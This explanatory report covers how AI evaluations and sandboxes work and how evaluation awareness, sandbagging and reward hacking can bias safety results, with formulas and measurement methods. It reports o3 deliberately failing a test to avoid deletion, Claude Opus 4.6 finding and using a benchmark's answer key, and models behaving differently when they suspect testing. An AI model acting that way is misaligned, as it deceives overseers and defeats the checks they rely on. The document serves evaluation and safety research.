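# Designing AI Evaluations and Containment for Systems That Can Recognise Tests and Find Their Faults

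## What evaluations, sandboxes and evaluation awareness are

An AI evaluation is a test in which someone gives an AI system an input and applies a rule to its output. Developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, run many evaluations before a release to help decide whether to release a model, to whom, and with which safeguards. This practice assumes that the system behaves in the test much as it will in use. Current systems weaken this assumption because they can often tell a test from real use and can program well enough to find mistakes in the test itself.

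### The parts of a test

A language model on its own only takes in and produces text, so it cannot open a file or run a program. An agent is a model that acts through tools over many steps. The software that turns a model into an agent is the agent harness, which gives the model instructions and tools, carries out its requests and returns the results. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, from Claude's developer Anthropic, distinguishes this from the evaluation harness, which starts the runs, records them and adds up the scores. A score always reflects both the model and its agent harness, so a poor agent harness can make a capable model look weak.

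The other parts are the task (one problem with defined inputs and a criterion for success), the sandbox (an isolated computing environment meant to limit what the agent can reach) and the scorer (the program or model that determines whether the agent completed the task). Anthropic calls the scorer a "grader".

Anthropic outlines a coding task that shows how these fit together. The agent has to fix a fault in an application's login that lets users in when they leave the password field empty. The evaluation harness sets up a sandbox with a fresh copy of the application's code, then sends the model a prompt that describes the problem and lists the tools for reading files, editing files and running tests. The model responds with a request to read the login code. The harness carries out the request inside the sandbox and adds the file's contents to the conversation, which the model uses to produce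 its next request. This loop continues until the model reports that the work is finished or reaches a limit. Many models also write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before or between actions. The transcript is the complete record of outputs, tool calls and reasoning.

The scorer then tries an empty password and a missing one on the repaired application, and checks that the application rejects both. It can also look in the security log for a record of the blocked attempt, scan the code for common defects, and have a second model grade the code's quality against a written rubric. The designer chooses whether every check must pass or a weighted total must reach a threshold. The agent's own closing statement should not affect the score. Anthropic's engineers point out that an agent may say it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database.

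A single run is weak evidence because a model's output varies between runs. Designers therefore repeat each task and call each attempt a trial. If trials are independent and each succeeds with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success in $k$ trials is $1-(1-p)^k$, which engineers write as pass@k. The chance that all $k$ succeed is $p^k$, written pass^k. With $p = 0.75$ and three trials, pass@3 is about 98% and pass^3 is about 42%. Pass@k is the relevant measure of whether a model could help an attacker, since an attacker can try again. Rare misbehaviour is harder to catch. If a model does something harmful once in a thousand runs, a hundred trials have about a 90% chance of missing it.

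This arithmetic holds only if the trials are independent, which requires the sandbox to give each one a clean environment. Sandboxes also help contain the model. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes several barriers around models in research: sandboxes that restrict a model's privileges, virtual machines that separate its work from the underlying computer, and network perimeters that cut the whole cluster off from the internet. OpenAI relies on these barriers most at the research stage because it cannot yet rely on the model to behave well. Its *Securing our frontier model training environment* explains that models in development may not have finished their safety training. An attack by OpenAI's agents on the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026 led OpenAI to stop relying on sandboxing alone.

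Containment can make a test easier for a model to recognise, because each difference between the test machine and the setting in which most customers use a model is a possible clue. The test machine may have no live internet, only a few files and one neatly described problem.

### Capability, propensity and the decisions that rest on them

The login task is a capability evaluation, which tests what a system can do when it tries. A propensity evaluation tests what a system tends to do when it has a choice. The same sandbox could work for both. If the agent has permission to edit the tests as well as the code, a designer can see whether it repairs the login or rewrites the tests so that they pass.

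In safety work, capability evaluations mostly test for dangerous abilities. O'Brien's *Evaluation Awareness* lists tests of knowledge about biological and chemical agents, of offensive cyber skill, and of whether a model can copy itself across the internet without help. Its examples of propensity tests check whether models resist shutdown, conceal important information, or tell users what they want to hear. Propensity results matter more as capability results become less reassuring, because the risk from a model with a dangerous ability depends heavily on whether it would use it.

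Developers' safety frameworks use such results to guide decisions. O'Brien notes that Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework all tie deployment, safeguards and monitoring to risk thresholds that evaluations inform. Anthropic's *Claude 3 Model Card* gives an early example. Before the 2024 release, Anthropic tested whether the model could make progress on tasks such as gathering resources and surviving without human help. It decided beforehand that passing at least half the tasks would cross a warning line, and it counted one success in ten attempts as a pass. The testers used a version of the model that refused fewer requests, so that refusals would not hide ability. The model failed at least three of the five tasks, which kept it below the line. It also stayed below the lines for biological and cyber capabilities,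 and Anthropic classified the whole Claude 3 family at the second of its AI Safety Levels, with that level's precautions. Anthropic added that the results did not comprehensively rule out risk.

GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the policy of that time committed Anthropic to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level. The company rewrote the policy in February 2026 around Risk Reports, which estimate risk across all its deployed models. The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) effective from July includes procedures for external review of those reports. Clear thresholds had meanwhile become harder to apply. Anthropic (2026) judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automating AI research, but conceded that confidently ruling this out was becoming harder and required assessments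 "more subjective than we would like".

In many cases, test results still directly determine which safeguards a developer applies. Anthropic's assessments led it to release Claude Sonnet 5.5 with the same protections against chemical and biological misuse that it had applied to Claude Opus 5. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three areas of capability, including cybersecurity and the combined area of biology and chemistry. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that the company's model Astra met the framework's Critical threshold for cybersecurity. OpenAI judged that, with the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. This finding triggered a requirement for stronger safeguards. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin,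 2026) reported in August that the framework was under revision. The rules are also increasingly connected to law. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a companion document that relates its practices to Californian and European requirements.

Developers run much of this testing on their own models. Outside evaluators add a check, but its value depends on how much access they have. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes a programme that places staff from four outside organisations at OpenAI as "embedded assessors". Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, objected that the assessors had narrow remits and no access to the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that it expects to deepen such arrangements and that no standards for them exist yet.

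### Evaluation awareness

The first well-known sign that a model might notice a test came with the release of Claude 3, which AIwire (2024) covered on 4 March. Anthropic had given the largest version, Claude 3 Opus, a "needle in a haystack" test, in which the tester hides one sentence in a large body of documents and asks a question that only this sentence answers. Claude 3 Opus found the sentence about 99% of the time. In one run, the documents dealt with programming languages, startups and finding work one loves, and the hidden sentence named the best combination of pizza toppings. The model answered correctly, then remarked that the sentence seemed out of place and might have been "inserted as a joke or to test if I was paying attention".

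The remark did not distort the measurement, since the answer was still correct. But Anthropic warned that the task's contrived nature could become a limitation as models improved.

Evaluation awareness is a system's ability to tell a test from real use. A model shows this ability when it reads two transcripts and correctly picks out the one from a benchmark. A system can have the ability without using it, so recognition is a narrower term for when a system believes it is being tested in a particular run. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) make a similar distinction in *EvalDetectBench*. They measure the capability but not a model's propensity to consider the question unprompted and act on the answer, which they describe as much harder to measure.

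Verbalised awareness is when a system states in its output or written reasoning that it recognises a test. The pizza remark is a hedged example, since the model also allowed for a joke. Li and colleagues stress that counting such remarks gives only a lower bound on how often models recognise tests, because a model may recognise one and write nothing about it. Models that produce no chain of thought hardly ever mention tests, but that is poor evidence that they don't notice them.

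Li and colleagues credit the first systematic study of evaluation awareness to Needham and colleagues (2025), who collected 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources and asked models to classify each as a test or real use. In 2024, Laine and colleagues had included a similar exercise with short text excerpts in a broader dataset on what models know about their own situation. Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, found that simple linear measurements of the internal activations of Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, an openly available model, could help separate test prompts from real ones. In the newer work of Li and colleagues, all twelve models did clearly better than guessing, with AUROC between 0.76 and 0.89 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect).

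Nguyen and colleagues compare the problem to one in psychology, where people who know they are in a study may act differently. They cite a systematic review of this, usually called the Hawthorne effect. In both fields, measuring behaviour can change it. Asking a subject whether something looks like a test can also suggest that it is one, which is a worse problem.

The comparison with a volunteer in a psychology study fails on how the subject learns of the test and why its behaviour changes. A volunteer has usually agreed to take part, and may then want to please the researcher or avoid embarrassment. A model often has to infer that it is being tested from the text it receives, and the cues can be shallow. In the Llama study, prompts with more structure or formatting tended to register as tests, as did real users' maths questions that resembled benchmark problems. "Awareness" here means an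 ability to distinguish between situations, and does not imply that the model has experiences or gets nervous. Unlike psychologists working with a volunteer, researchers can also restart a model from the same point many times with one detail changed, and can read or change its internal activations during a run.

### Faults, sandbagging and the design assumption

A system can also distort a result by exploiting how the test is built, whether or not it recognises the test. Reward hacking means earning a good score in a way that the task's designers did not intend. In some of its internal tests, Anthropic saw Claude gain an unfair advantage by examining the version history that earlier trials had left in the environment. The fault lay in the sandbox for keeping that history. Programmers routinely read a project's history, so doing so does not require any intent to deceive.

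Unintended routes do not always raise a model's score, either. In a flight-booking test, Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in an airline's policy and came up with a better solution for the customer than the designers had foreseen, but the scorer marked it as a failure.

Sandbagging is deliberately performing below one's ability. O'Brien describes a 2025 experiment by OpenAI and the evaluation group Apollo Research in which the model o3, while taking a chemistry test, found a note saying that high-scoring models would be deleted. It worked out the correct answers and then submitted answers that earned a failing score, although nobody had instructed it to preserve itself. Because the experimenters supplied the incentive, the experiment shows that a model can sandbag, but not how often this happens in ordinary tests.

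Recognising a test can therefore skew a model's results in either direction. In a capability evaluation, the model may hide an ability, or use its knowledge of the test to appear more able than it is. In a propensity evaluation, it may behave well because it is being observed. Li and colleagues point out that it may also behave badly because it takes the scenario for a simulation in which actions have no consequences.

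A careful designer assumes that the system may recognise the test, may find faults in it, and may act on either. This assumption is a precaution, and it does not imply that every system does these things or that those that do have hostile aims. It is worth making because a designer who wrongly leaves it out may clear a dangerous model for release or let an agent out of its sandbox. If the assumption is wrong for a given model, the designer has only put unnecessary effort into realism, clean scoring and containment.

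The assumption that a system may have noticed the test could be used to dismiss every good result, since any well-behaved model might have noticed. It is useful only if the designer then checks whether the system did notice and whether that changed its behaviour. In December 2026 OpenAI reported a study of models that often engage in "metagaming", or reasoning about the test and what it rewards. According to OpenAI's *How we measure alignment*, these models respected warnings more often in production than in comparable test cases, the reverse of what one would expect if they were behaving well because they were being tested. Applying a fixed discount to good test results would therefore have moved the estimate of production behaviour in the wrong direction. The models that scored better in the test still tended to do better in production, so the test remained useful for comparing them.

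OpenAI warns in the same post that environments that seemed realistic to one generation of models may be easy for the next to identify as artificial. A designer who reuses an old test therefore has to repeat such a check with the new model.

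## Stating what a test must show when the system may recognise it

Before checking whether recognition distorted a result, a designer needs to write down what the result is supposed to show. "The model is safe with customers' files" is too vague to test, and too vague for anyone to work out how recognition could make it false.

### Writing the claim down

*The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026) proposes a "claim specification record" to accompany each evaluation. The record includes the exact wording of the claim, the behaviour it concerns, the scoring rule, whether a higher score is safer or riskier, the setting in which people will use the system, the source of the evidence and the exact model version. It also includes the claim's logical form, because a system's recognition of the test weakens some forms of claim more than others.

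Suppose a coding agent can delete files. "The agent can destroy a customer's data" is an existence claim, and a single run in which it does so is enough to establish it, whether or not the agent believed it was being tested. "The agent destroys data without permission in about 0.5% of sessions" is a prevalence claim, and a test supports it for customers only if the agent behaves with them as it did in the test. "The agent does so in fewer than 1% of sessions" is a threshold claim. If a developer makes this claim about ordinary customer use, a modest bias in the test can make the claim appear true when it is false.

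*Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) recommends setting the standard of evidence before testing wherever feasible, and justifying it by how severe and how reversible the errors would be. For the coding agent, this means deciding in advance on the limit, the number of runs and how to treat runs that the agent recognises as tests. Otherwise a developer could keep those runs only when the results look good.

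### How recognition biases a failure rate

A failure here is a session in which the system destroys data without permission. Let $r$ be the share of test sessions that the system classifies as tests, and $q$ the share of real sessions that it classifies as tests. Let $b_T$ be the system's failure rate in sessions it classifies as tests, and $b_R$ its failure rate in sessions it classifies as real.

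In the test, a share $r$ of the runs fail at the rate $b_T$ and the rest fail at the rate $b_R$. Real use follows the same pattern with $q$ in place of $r$:

$$P_{\text{test}} = r\,b_T + (1-r)\,b_R$$

$$P_{\text{use}} = q\,b_T + (1-q)\,b_R$$

Subtracting the first from the second and collecting terms gives the gap:

$$P_{\text{use}} - P_{\text{test}} = (r-q)(b_R-b_T)$$

A positive gap means the system fails more often in use than in the test. Vishwarupe and colleagues define the same quantity with the opposite sign and do not split it into what the system believes and how it then acts.

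Suppose the agent recognises 90% of test runs and mistakes 10% of real uses for tests. It fails 0.1% of the time when it believes it is being tested and 5% of the time when it believes the use is real. Its expected failure rate in testing is then $0.9 \times 0.1\% + 0.1 \times 5\% = 0.59\%$, which is under the 1% limit. Its expected failure rate in real use is $0.1 \times 0.1\% + 0.9 \times 5\% = 4.51\%$, more than four times the limit.

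The gap closes if $r = q$, which happens when the system cannot tell tests from real use, or if $b_R = b_T$, which means that its belief makes no difference to what it does. The designer aims for both. Because the gap is a product, halving each factor cuts it to a quarter.

| Case | $r$ | $q$ | $b_T$ | $b_R$ | Test rate | Real-use rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked example | 90% | 10% | 0.1% | 5% | 0.59% | 4.51% |
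| Tests look like real use | 10% | 10% | 0.1% | 5% | 4.51% | 4.51% |
| Belief makes no difference | 90% | 10% | 5% | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Recognition is rarer | 16% | 1% | 0.1% | 5% | 4.22% | 4.95% |
| Behaviour is worse in supposed tests | 90% | 10% | 5% | 0.1% | 4.51% | 0.59% |

A test is accurate if the system behaves the same way whether or not it believes it is being tested, but the system may still be unsafe. For example, an agent might destroy data in 5% of sessions under either belief.

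The recognition rates in the fourth case come from Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), which describes a method for translating a model's internal activations into readable text. The text showed signs of evaluation awareness 16% of the time on a test for destructive coding actions, and in under 1% of real conversations that users had agreed to share. If these figures are roughly $r$ and $q$, the bias in the example shrinks to less than one percentage point. This is somewhat reassuring, but the translations can be wrong, and the failure rates in the table are invented. Vishwarupe and colleagues point out that nobody had measured how the model behaved on the same tasks in matched, realistic conditions.

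Recognition does not distort the result if it happens equally often in real use. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) separate suspicion caused by the task from suspicion caused by the environment, such as an implausible reply from a tool. Their tests ask a model to help with safety research inside an AI company. A model might find such a request suspicious in tests and in real use alike, in which case $r$ and $q$ are both high and the test still represents use. But companies may not yet use models for such tasks. Once they do so routinely, a model may stop being suspicious, which would lower $q$ and create a gap between $r$ and $q$ that did not exist when the test was run.

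*Evaluation Awareness as a Threat to External Validity in AI Evaluations* argues that, without mitigation, evaluation awareness compromises the validity of conclusions drawn from evaluations. The formula supports a more conditional claim, that awareness biases a failure rate only if the system recognises tests more often than it mistakes real use for a test, and also acts on the belief that it is being tested. A designer who has checked neither condition cannot rule out this bias.

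Running the same test more times does not help with this. Vishwarupe and colleagues prove that a score averaged over test-like and realistic settings cannot reveal the gap between them. Their proof compares a model that always shows a behaviour in tests and never in use with one that shows it half the time everywhere, so both average 50%. Similarly, a failure rate of 0.59% in tests fits both the agent in the worked example and a harmless agent that never notices tests and fails 0.59% of the time everywhere.

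A designer can still calculate how much recognition a claim can tolerate. In the worst case, every failure came from an unrecognised run and the system takes all real use for real, so the real-use failure rate is $P_{\text{test}}/(1-r)$. With a test failure rate of 0.59%, this stays under 1% as long as $r$ is below 41%. Leaving sampling error aside, the developer can therefore defend the 1% limit without knowing $b_T$ or $b_R$ if there is good evidence that the system recognised fewer than four in ten test runs.

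### When the test finds no failures

If the true failure rate is $p$ and the runs are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in $n$ runs is $(1-p)^n$. The upper bound at 95% confidence is the value of $p$ that makes this chance 5%. It is close to $3/n$, an approximation called the rule of three. If 1,000 runs produce no failures, the upper bound is about 0.3%. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) gives bounds for the sizes of two existing benchmarks: 0.57% after 520 prompts without a failure and 0.14% after 2,100.

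The 0.3% bounds the failure rate in the test, but the developer's claim is about customers. If the agent failed to recognise only 100 of the 1,000 runs as tests, those 100 are the only evidence about $b_R$, and they bound it near 3%. If the agent takes 90% of real uses for real, its failure rate with customers could then be about 2.7%, even with no failures in 1,000 runs. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that the rule also applies to subgroups in drug safety. If a trial of 1,000 patients found no cases of a side effect but included only 100 women, it would leave a possible risk to women of about 3%.

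Kaur calculates that ruling out a 1% failure rate at this level of confidence takes 299 clean trials. If the agent recognises 90% of runs as tests, the developer needs about 2,990 runs to get 299 that it doesn't recognise. More runs can compensate for recognition, but the number needed grows without limit as $r$ approaches 1.

To bound $b_R$, a tester needs to know how many runs went unrecognised. If no run fails, it does not matter which runs those were, but the tester would normally count them by sorting the runs one by one. Without that sorting or a separate estimate of $r$, the number could be zero, and a thousand clean runs would put no bound on $b_R$. If a run does fail, the tester also needs to know whether it was one of the unrecognised runs. One failure among the 100 unrecognised runs raises the bound to about 4.7%, while one among the other 900 leaves it near 3%.

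It is hard to tell in which runs the model recognised the test. Anthropic's model never mentioned a test in the destructive-coding runs, so a tester who relied on its remarks would have counted every run as unrecognised. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) explains that asking the model afterwards does not reveal whether it had recognised the test while doing the task. That study uses a model prepared so that a marker labels each run it recognises, but ordinary models have no such marker.

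*Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (Srivastava, 2026) proves a general limit on how accurately testers who see only outputs can estimate a model's real-use risk. The model has a hidden internal state that is rare in tests and common in use, and its real-use risk is the same kind of weighted average as above. The model's belief that it is in real use could be such a state. If the state arises in one test run in 1,000 and the tester makes 100 runs, even the best estimate of real-use risk has a worst-case expected error of at least a fifth of the risk that the state adds. The proof assumes that a safe and an unsafe model behave identically outside the hidden state. It shows that safe outputs in testing cannot rule out such an unsafe model, but it is not evidence that any particular model is one.

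The bounds also assume that runs are independent and that the scorer judges them correctly. Designers often write many prompts from one template, and Kaur shows how much this can reduce the information a test provides. With 25 prompts per template and a correlation of 0.1 between their results, 1,000 prompts carry roughly as much information as 290 independent ones. If the system recognises the test by its template, the unrecognised runs may all come from a handful of templates.

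*Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises anyone reading "no serious adverse effects were seen" to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked. The same question applies to a test's scorer. When Souly and colleagues tested whether four models would sabotage safety research, their automated scorer flagged some runs, but people who checked a sample of these found only false alarms. With no confirmed sabotage to calibrate against, the team found the scorer hard to tune and relied on human review. Kaur's remedy is a positive control, in which the tester runs the procedure on a reference model known to have the dangerous trait and measures how often the procedure catches it. But if the target hides the trait when it notices a test and the reference model does not, the control overstates how often the procedure would catch the trait in the target.

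### What the formula leaves out

The formula sorts every run into one of two beliefs, but a system may be only 30% confident that it is in a test. It may also misbehave only when it is almost certain that the use is real. Souly and colleagues acknowledge that their tests could miss a model that sabotages research only when it is highly confident of not being caught. For such a model, a run with mild suspicion counts as unrecognised but provides no evidence about whether it would sabotage research. It is also unclear whether awareness is a single quantity. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) compared several ways of measuring it in openly available models and found at least three weakly related traits, with only one of 15 correlations statistically significant. An estimate of $r$ may therefore depend considerably on the method used to measure awareness.

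Tests and real use also differ in ways that have nothing to do with belief. Customers bring longer projects, stranger requests and messier files. If the failure rates in real use are $b'_T$ and $b'_R$, the full gap is

$$(r-q)(b_R-b_T) + q(b'_T-b_T) + (1-q)(b'_R-b_R)$$

and a designer who achieves both aims has removed only the first term. Kaur compared two widely used sets of harmful test prompts with 9,089 real user queries and found the test prompts about three times as similar to one another as to the real queries. The real queries were mostly ordinary use, so the comparison leaves open how well the prompts represent deliberate attacks.

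The same problem affects attempts to estimate $b_T$ and $b_R$ by sorting test runs. *SayDo* (2026), a safety benchmark for models that control robots, found that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the episodes in which its reasoning showed suspicion of a test and in 39% of the others. Some of that difference may come from the tasks, since a blatantly hazardous task could be both easier to refuse and easier to recognise as a test. Separating the effect of the model's belief from that of the task requires experiments that change the belief and hold the task fixed.

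Finally, a single $b_T$ combines two beliefs, that someone is watching and that nothing is real, which can affect behaviour in opposite ways. In one *SayDo* episode, a model reasoned that it was in a simulated evaluation and that refusing might be the correct behaviour. It then guessed that the evaluation "probably wants the pour done" and poured. If such effects cancel out on average, $b_T$ may equal $b_R$ in one test and differ sharply from it in the next. Where the belief that nothing is real dominates, the test overstates the failure rate, as in the last case in the table. Even there, real uses that the system mistakes for tests account for 0.5 of the 0.59 percentage points of remaining real-use failures.

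### Why capability scores can err in either direction

The same arithmetic works for capability evaluations, with success rates in place of failure rates. Suppose a model can solve 60% of a set of dangerous tasks but deliberately solves only 10% when it recognises a test. If it recognises the test in 90% of runs, it scores 15%. In real use, where it suspects a test only 10% of the time, it would solve 55%. Sandbagging makes the score too low, which is the dangerous kind of error when a developer wants to claim that the model lacks an ability.

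Repeated attempts help if recognition varies from one attempt to the next. At a 15% success rate, ten independent attempts at a task have about an 80% chance of at least one success, which is enough for an existence claim. But if the model recognises the task itself, it will probably recognise it all ten times.

Reward hacking inflates test scores, whether or not the system recognises the test. Vishwarupe and colleagues report that Claude Opus 4.6, while taking BrowseComp, a test of web research, inferred from the style of the questions that it was probably facing a benchmark. It then identified the benchmark, found the answer key and used it. Customers' questions have no answer key, so the answers the model took from the key overstate how well it would do research for customers.

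When a model may have recognised the test, a high score is weak evidence that it will be a reliable research assistant. The score may still deserve attention as a warning about dangerous ability, because identifying the benchmark and finding its answers takes much of the skill that BrowseComp was built to measure. A model can also sandbag on some tasks and cheat on others and still get a plausible total, so the designer has to check each task separately for sandbagging and for cheating.

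## Measuring whether a system can tell a test from real use

To use the bias formula, a designer needs estimates of $r$ and $q$, the shares of test runs and of real sessions that the system takes for tests. Researchers can't directly observe what a system believes, so they use three indirect methods. They show a model finished transcripts and ask which come from tests, count how often it mentions a test in its reasoning without being asked, or train a linear probe, a simple classifier, to find a direction in the model's internal activations along which tests and real use differ.

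| Instrument | What the researcher needs | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Asking the model | The ability to send it prompts | Whether the model would have considered the question unasked |
| Counting its remarks | Its full chain of thought | Recognition that the model does not write down |
| Linear probe | Access to its activations | Whether the signal concerns testing or only the prompt's format, and whether the model uses it |

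### Asking a model to classify transcripts

According to The Decoder's *AI models can spot when they're being tested and act differently*, the 1,000 transcripts in the 2025 study by Needham and colleagues were split equally among four groups: chats from tests, chats from real use, agents' work in tests, and agents' work in real use. Nine models classified the transcripts as test or real use under five wordings of the question, and two people did the same for comparison. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest of the models, with an AUROC of 0.83 overall and 0.95 on the agents' transcripts.

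*Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (Devbunova, 2026) reports that the two human reviewers did better than the models, scoring about 0.92 overall. They scored 0.81 on chats, compared with 0.71 to 0.77 for the best models, and a nearly perfect 0.996 on agents' transcripts. An agent's session probably gives a reader more evidence than a short chat does. Two reviewers are too few to show how well people in general can do, so the human scores are only a rough reference point.

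EvalDetectBench, by Li and colleagues, keeps this method but changes the materials and the questions. It starts from 746 transcripts, 413 from 29 benchmarks and 333 from real use. The benchmarks include software repairs, graduate-level science questions and scenarios that give a model the chance to scheme. The largest source of real-use transcripts is a collection of coding sessions that users published. Thirteen of the real-use transcripts come from a set that shows agents misbehaving, for example by deleting data, so misbehaviour is not a sure sign of a test. For the agentic benchmarks, each model produces its own test transcripts.

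The labels record where a transcript came from, which may not match what happened in it. Twenty of the "real-use" transcripts use prompts from Anthropic's red-teaming data, in which people deliberately tried to provoke a model. A model that calls one of these a test is arguably right, but the benchmark counts the answer as an error.

The researchers then wrote 20 candidate questions. Seventeen ask more or less directly whether the interaction was a test. The other three ask indirectly, for instance whether a subtly wrong answer would have harmed anyone in the real world.

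For each model, Li and colleagues used a fifth of the transcripts to test all 21,699 combinations of up to five questions, and kept the combination with the highest AUROC. Needham and colleagues had picked five questions that worked well for GPT-4.1 and used them for every model. Li and colleagues found that this fixed set can understate a model's AUROC by up to 0.08. They list the selected questions for six models, and no question appears in all six sets.

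When so many combinations are tried on a small sample, the best score is partly due to luck. The researchers checked for this in four models by scoring transcripts that had not been used to choose the combination. Claude Sonnet 4.6 still reached 0.91, Claude Opus 4.6 0.90 and GPT-5.1 0.82. For GPT-5.4, the tailored set did no better than the old one.

The benchmark scores each transcript by the share of the chosen questions that the model answers with "test", so four such answers out of five give 0.8. It then pairs every test transcript with every real one, which makes about 137,500 pairs. AUROC is the share of these pairs in which the test transcript scores higher, with ties counting as half.

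The 12 models' AUROCs ranged from 0.76, for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5, to 0.89, for Claude Opus 4.6. The newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google scored highest in its family, and four openly available models scored between 0.78 and 0.81. Gemini 2.5 Pro had scored 0.83 in the earlier study, which used different transcripts and questions. An AUROC therefore depends on the material classified as well as the model, so comparing Opus 4.6's 0.89 with the human 0.92 does not show whether the model or humans are better.

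### What moves the score besides the model

A developer testing an unreleased model has no real-use transcripts from that model and must borrow them from others. To check whether borrowing matters, Li and colleagues had six models rate how closely transcripts resembled real use, with about 50 transcripts from each of six models. All the transcripts came from real use, so the model that produced them should not have affected the scores, but it accounted for 11.25% of the variance. All the judges, including those from rival companies, rated Claude Opus 4.5's transcripts as most like real use.

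Reply style seems to be the main cause. In a follow-up, the researchers kept only each user's first message and had the judges write their own replies. The share of variance associated with the model that wrote the original replies fell from 2.8% to 1.0%, and the ranking reversed. Requests sent to Opus 4.5 now looked the most like tests, a difference that its reply style had hidden.

Researchers at OpenAI proposed a remedy called resampling, which removes the last reply in a real conversation and has another model write a new one. Li and colleagues tried replacing up to nine of the final messages. The share of variance explained by the writer stayed between 8.4% and 11.3% and did not steadily decline as they replaced more messages, perhaps because the earlier messages were still in the original style.

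They recommend using real-use transcripts from the tested model's own family where these exist. Otherwise, they apply a statistical correction that shifts the scores slightly towards the pattern the judge shows on its own family's transcripts. The correction raised AUROC by 0.03 to 0.07 in the six closed models that received it. The range of 0.76 to 0.89 does not include this correction, so it probably understates how well those six can tell a test from real use.

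The wording of the question can matter even more. The researchers gave GPT-5.4 transcripts from two benchmarks, one of software repairs and one of office work. When they asked whether the motive was to accomplish a practical task or to measure performance, it chose measurement for at most 5% of the transcripts. When they asked whether the same transcripts came from a benchmark or from production, it chose the benchmark for more than 89%.

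Both of these seemingly opposite answers can be right, since a benchmark can consist of practical tasks. GPT-5.4 may have had a consistent view that is hidden by averaging its answers. For a safety test, it matters which of these beliefs would affect the model's behaviour. A model that thinks "this is a benchmark, but the work is useful" might act just as it does for a customer, and the classification scores cannot show whether it would.

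### From AUROC to $r$ and $q$

AUROC measures how well a model ranks transcripts, while the bias formula needs $r-q$, so some assumption has to connect them. Suppose that each session gives the system an internal score for how test-like it seems. Let these scores follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1 in real use, and one with mean $d$ and the same variance in tests. The difference between a random test score and a random real score then has mean $d$ and variance 2, which gives

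$$\text{AUROC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{d}{\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. If the system takes a session for a test whenever its score exceeds a threshold $t$, then $r=\Phi(d-t)$ and $q=\Phi(-t)$. The gap is widest when the threshold lies halfway between the two means:

$$\max(r-q) = 2\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{d}{2}\right)-1$$

| AUROC | Largest $r-q$, normal scores | Largest $r-q$, other score shapes |
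|---|---|---|
| 0.76 | 0.38 | 0.52 |
| 0.83 | 0.50 | 0.66 |
| 0.89 | 0.61 | 0.78 |
| 0.95 | 0.76 | 0.90 |

The last column drops the normality assumption and requires only that a higher score always means a test is more likely. The ceiling is then $2\times\text{AUROC}-1$. A system reaches it when its scores take only two values, as when it sorts sessions into "test" and "real".

The coding agent in the earlier worked example had $r-q=0.8$. Under the normal assumption, a gap that large requires an AUROC of about 0.965, which is higher than any model's score in EvalDetectBench. Smaller gaps still matter. With that agent's failure rates of 0.1% in supposed tests and 5% in supposed real use, a gap of 0.61 would hide about 3 percentage points of failures, and a gap of 0.38 would hide about 1.9. Either could mean that an agent that appeared to meet a 1% limit actually exceeded it. If the correction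 for borrowed transcripts raised the AUROC of 0.89 to between 0.92 and 0.96, the largest gap would be between 0.68 and 0.78.

These ceilings describe an average over the whole collection, but a designer usually runs one test, and some tests are much easier to recognise than others. Souly and colleagues gave models ordinary coding tasks in a simulated environment and asked them to distinguish the resulting sessions from real ones. Most did worse than chance, and the best was right 62% of the time. But the same models could distinguish the team's research-sabotage scenarios from real sessions. A designer therefore has to measure recognition on the test in question, against transcripts that resemble the expected use.

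A system reaches the ceiling only if it sets its threshold well. If it takes nearly everything for a test, $r$ and $q$ are both close to 1 and there is hardly any gap between them. The models that Needham and colleagues studied all leaned this way, guessing "test" more often than the transcripts justified.

### Whether the question gives the answer away

Nguyen and colleagues worry that asking a model whether it is being tested primes it to think so. The Decoder reports that this happened in the study by Needham and colleagues, where some models cited the question at the end of the transcript as a reason to think they were in a test.

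AUROC partly protects against the effect of a suggestive question, as Li and colleagues argue. If the question raises all transcripts' scores by the same amount, their order and the AUROC stay the same. The protection fails if the question affects some transcripts more than others, for instance by raising suspicion mainly about ambiguous real ones. It also weakens near the top of the scale. A score based on five answers cannot exceed 1, so a strongly suggestive question can give tests and real sessions the same maximum score.

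A tester who estimates $r$ directly from the answers has no such protection. Suggestive wording in the question makes a model label more transcripts "test", whether they come from tests or real use. The shares of test and real transcripts labelled "test" are therefore poor estimates of $r$ and $q$, even when the AUROC is sound.

One way to reduce the problem is to ask an open question. In Apollo Research's *Claude Sonnet 3.7 (often) knows when it's in alignment evaluations* (2025), researchers gave models transcripts and asked only for a one-sentence guess at why the interaction took place. Claude 3.7 Sonnet nearly always identified scenarios about subverting its developers as tests of its alignment, meaning whether it acts as they intend, so it can evidently reach that conclusion without the word "evaluation" in the question. The measure was still noisy, since GPT-4.5 gave this answer less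 often when the same transcript came in a different file format.

### What models write when nobody asks

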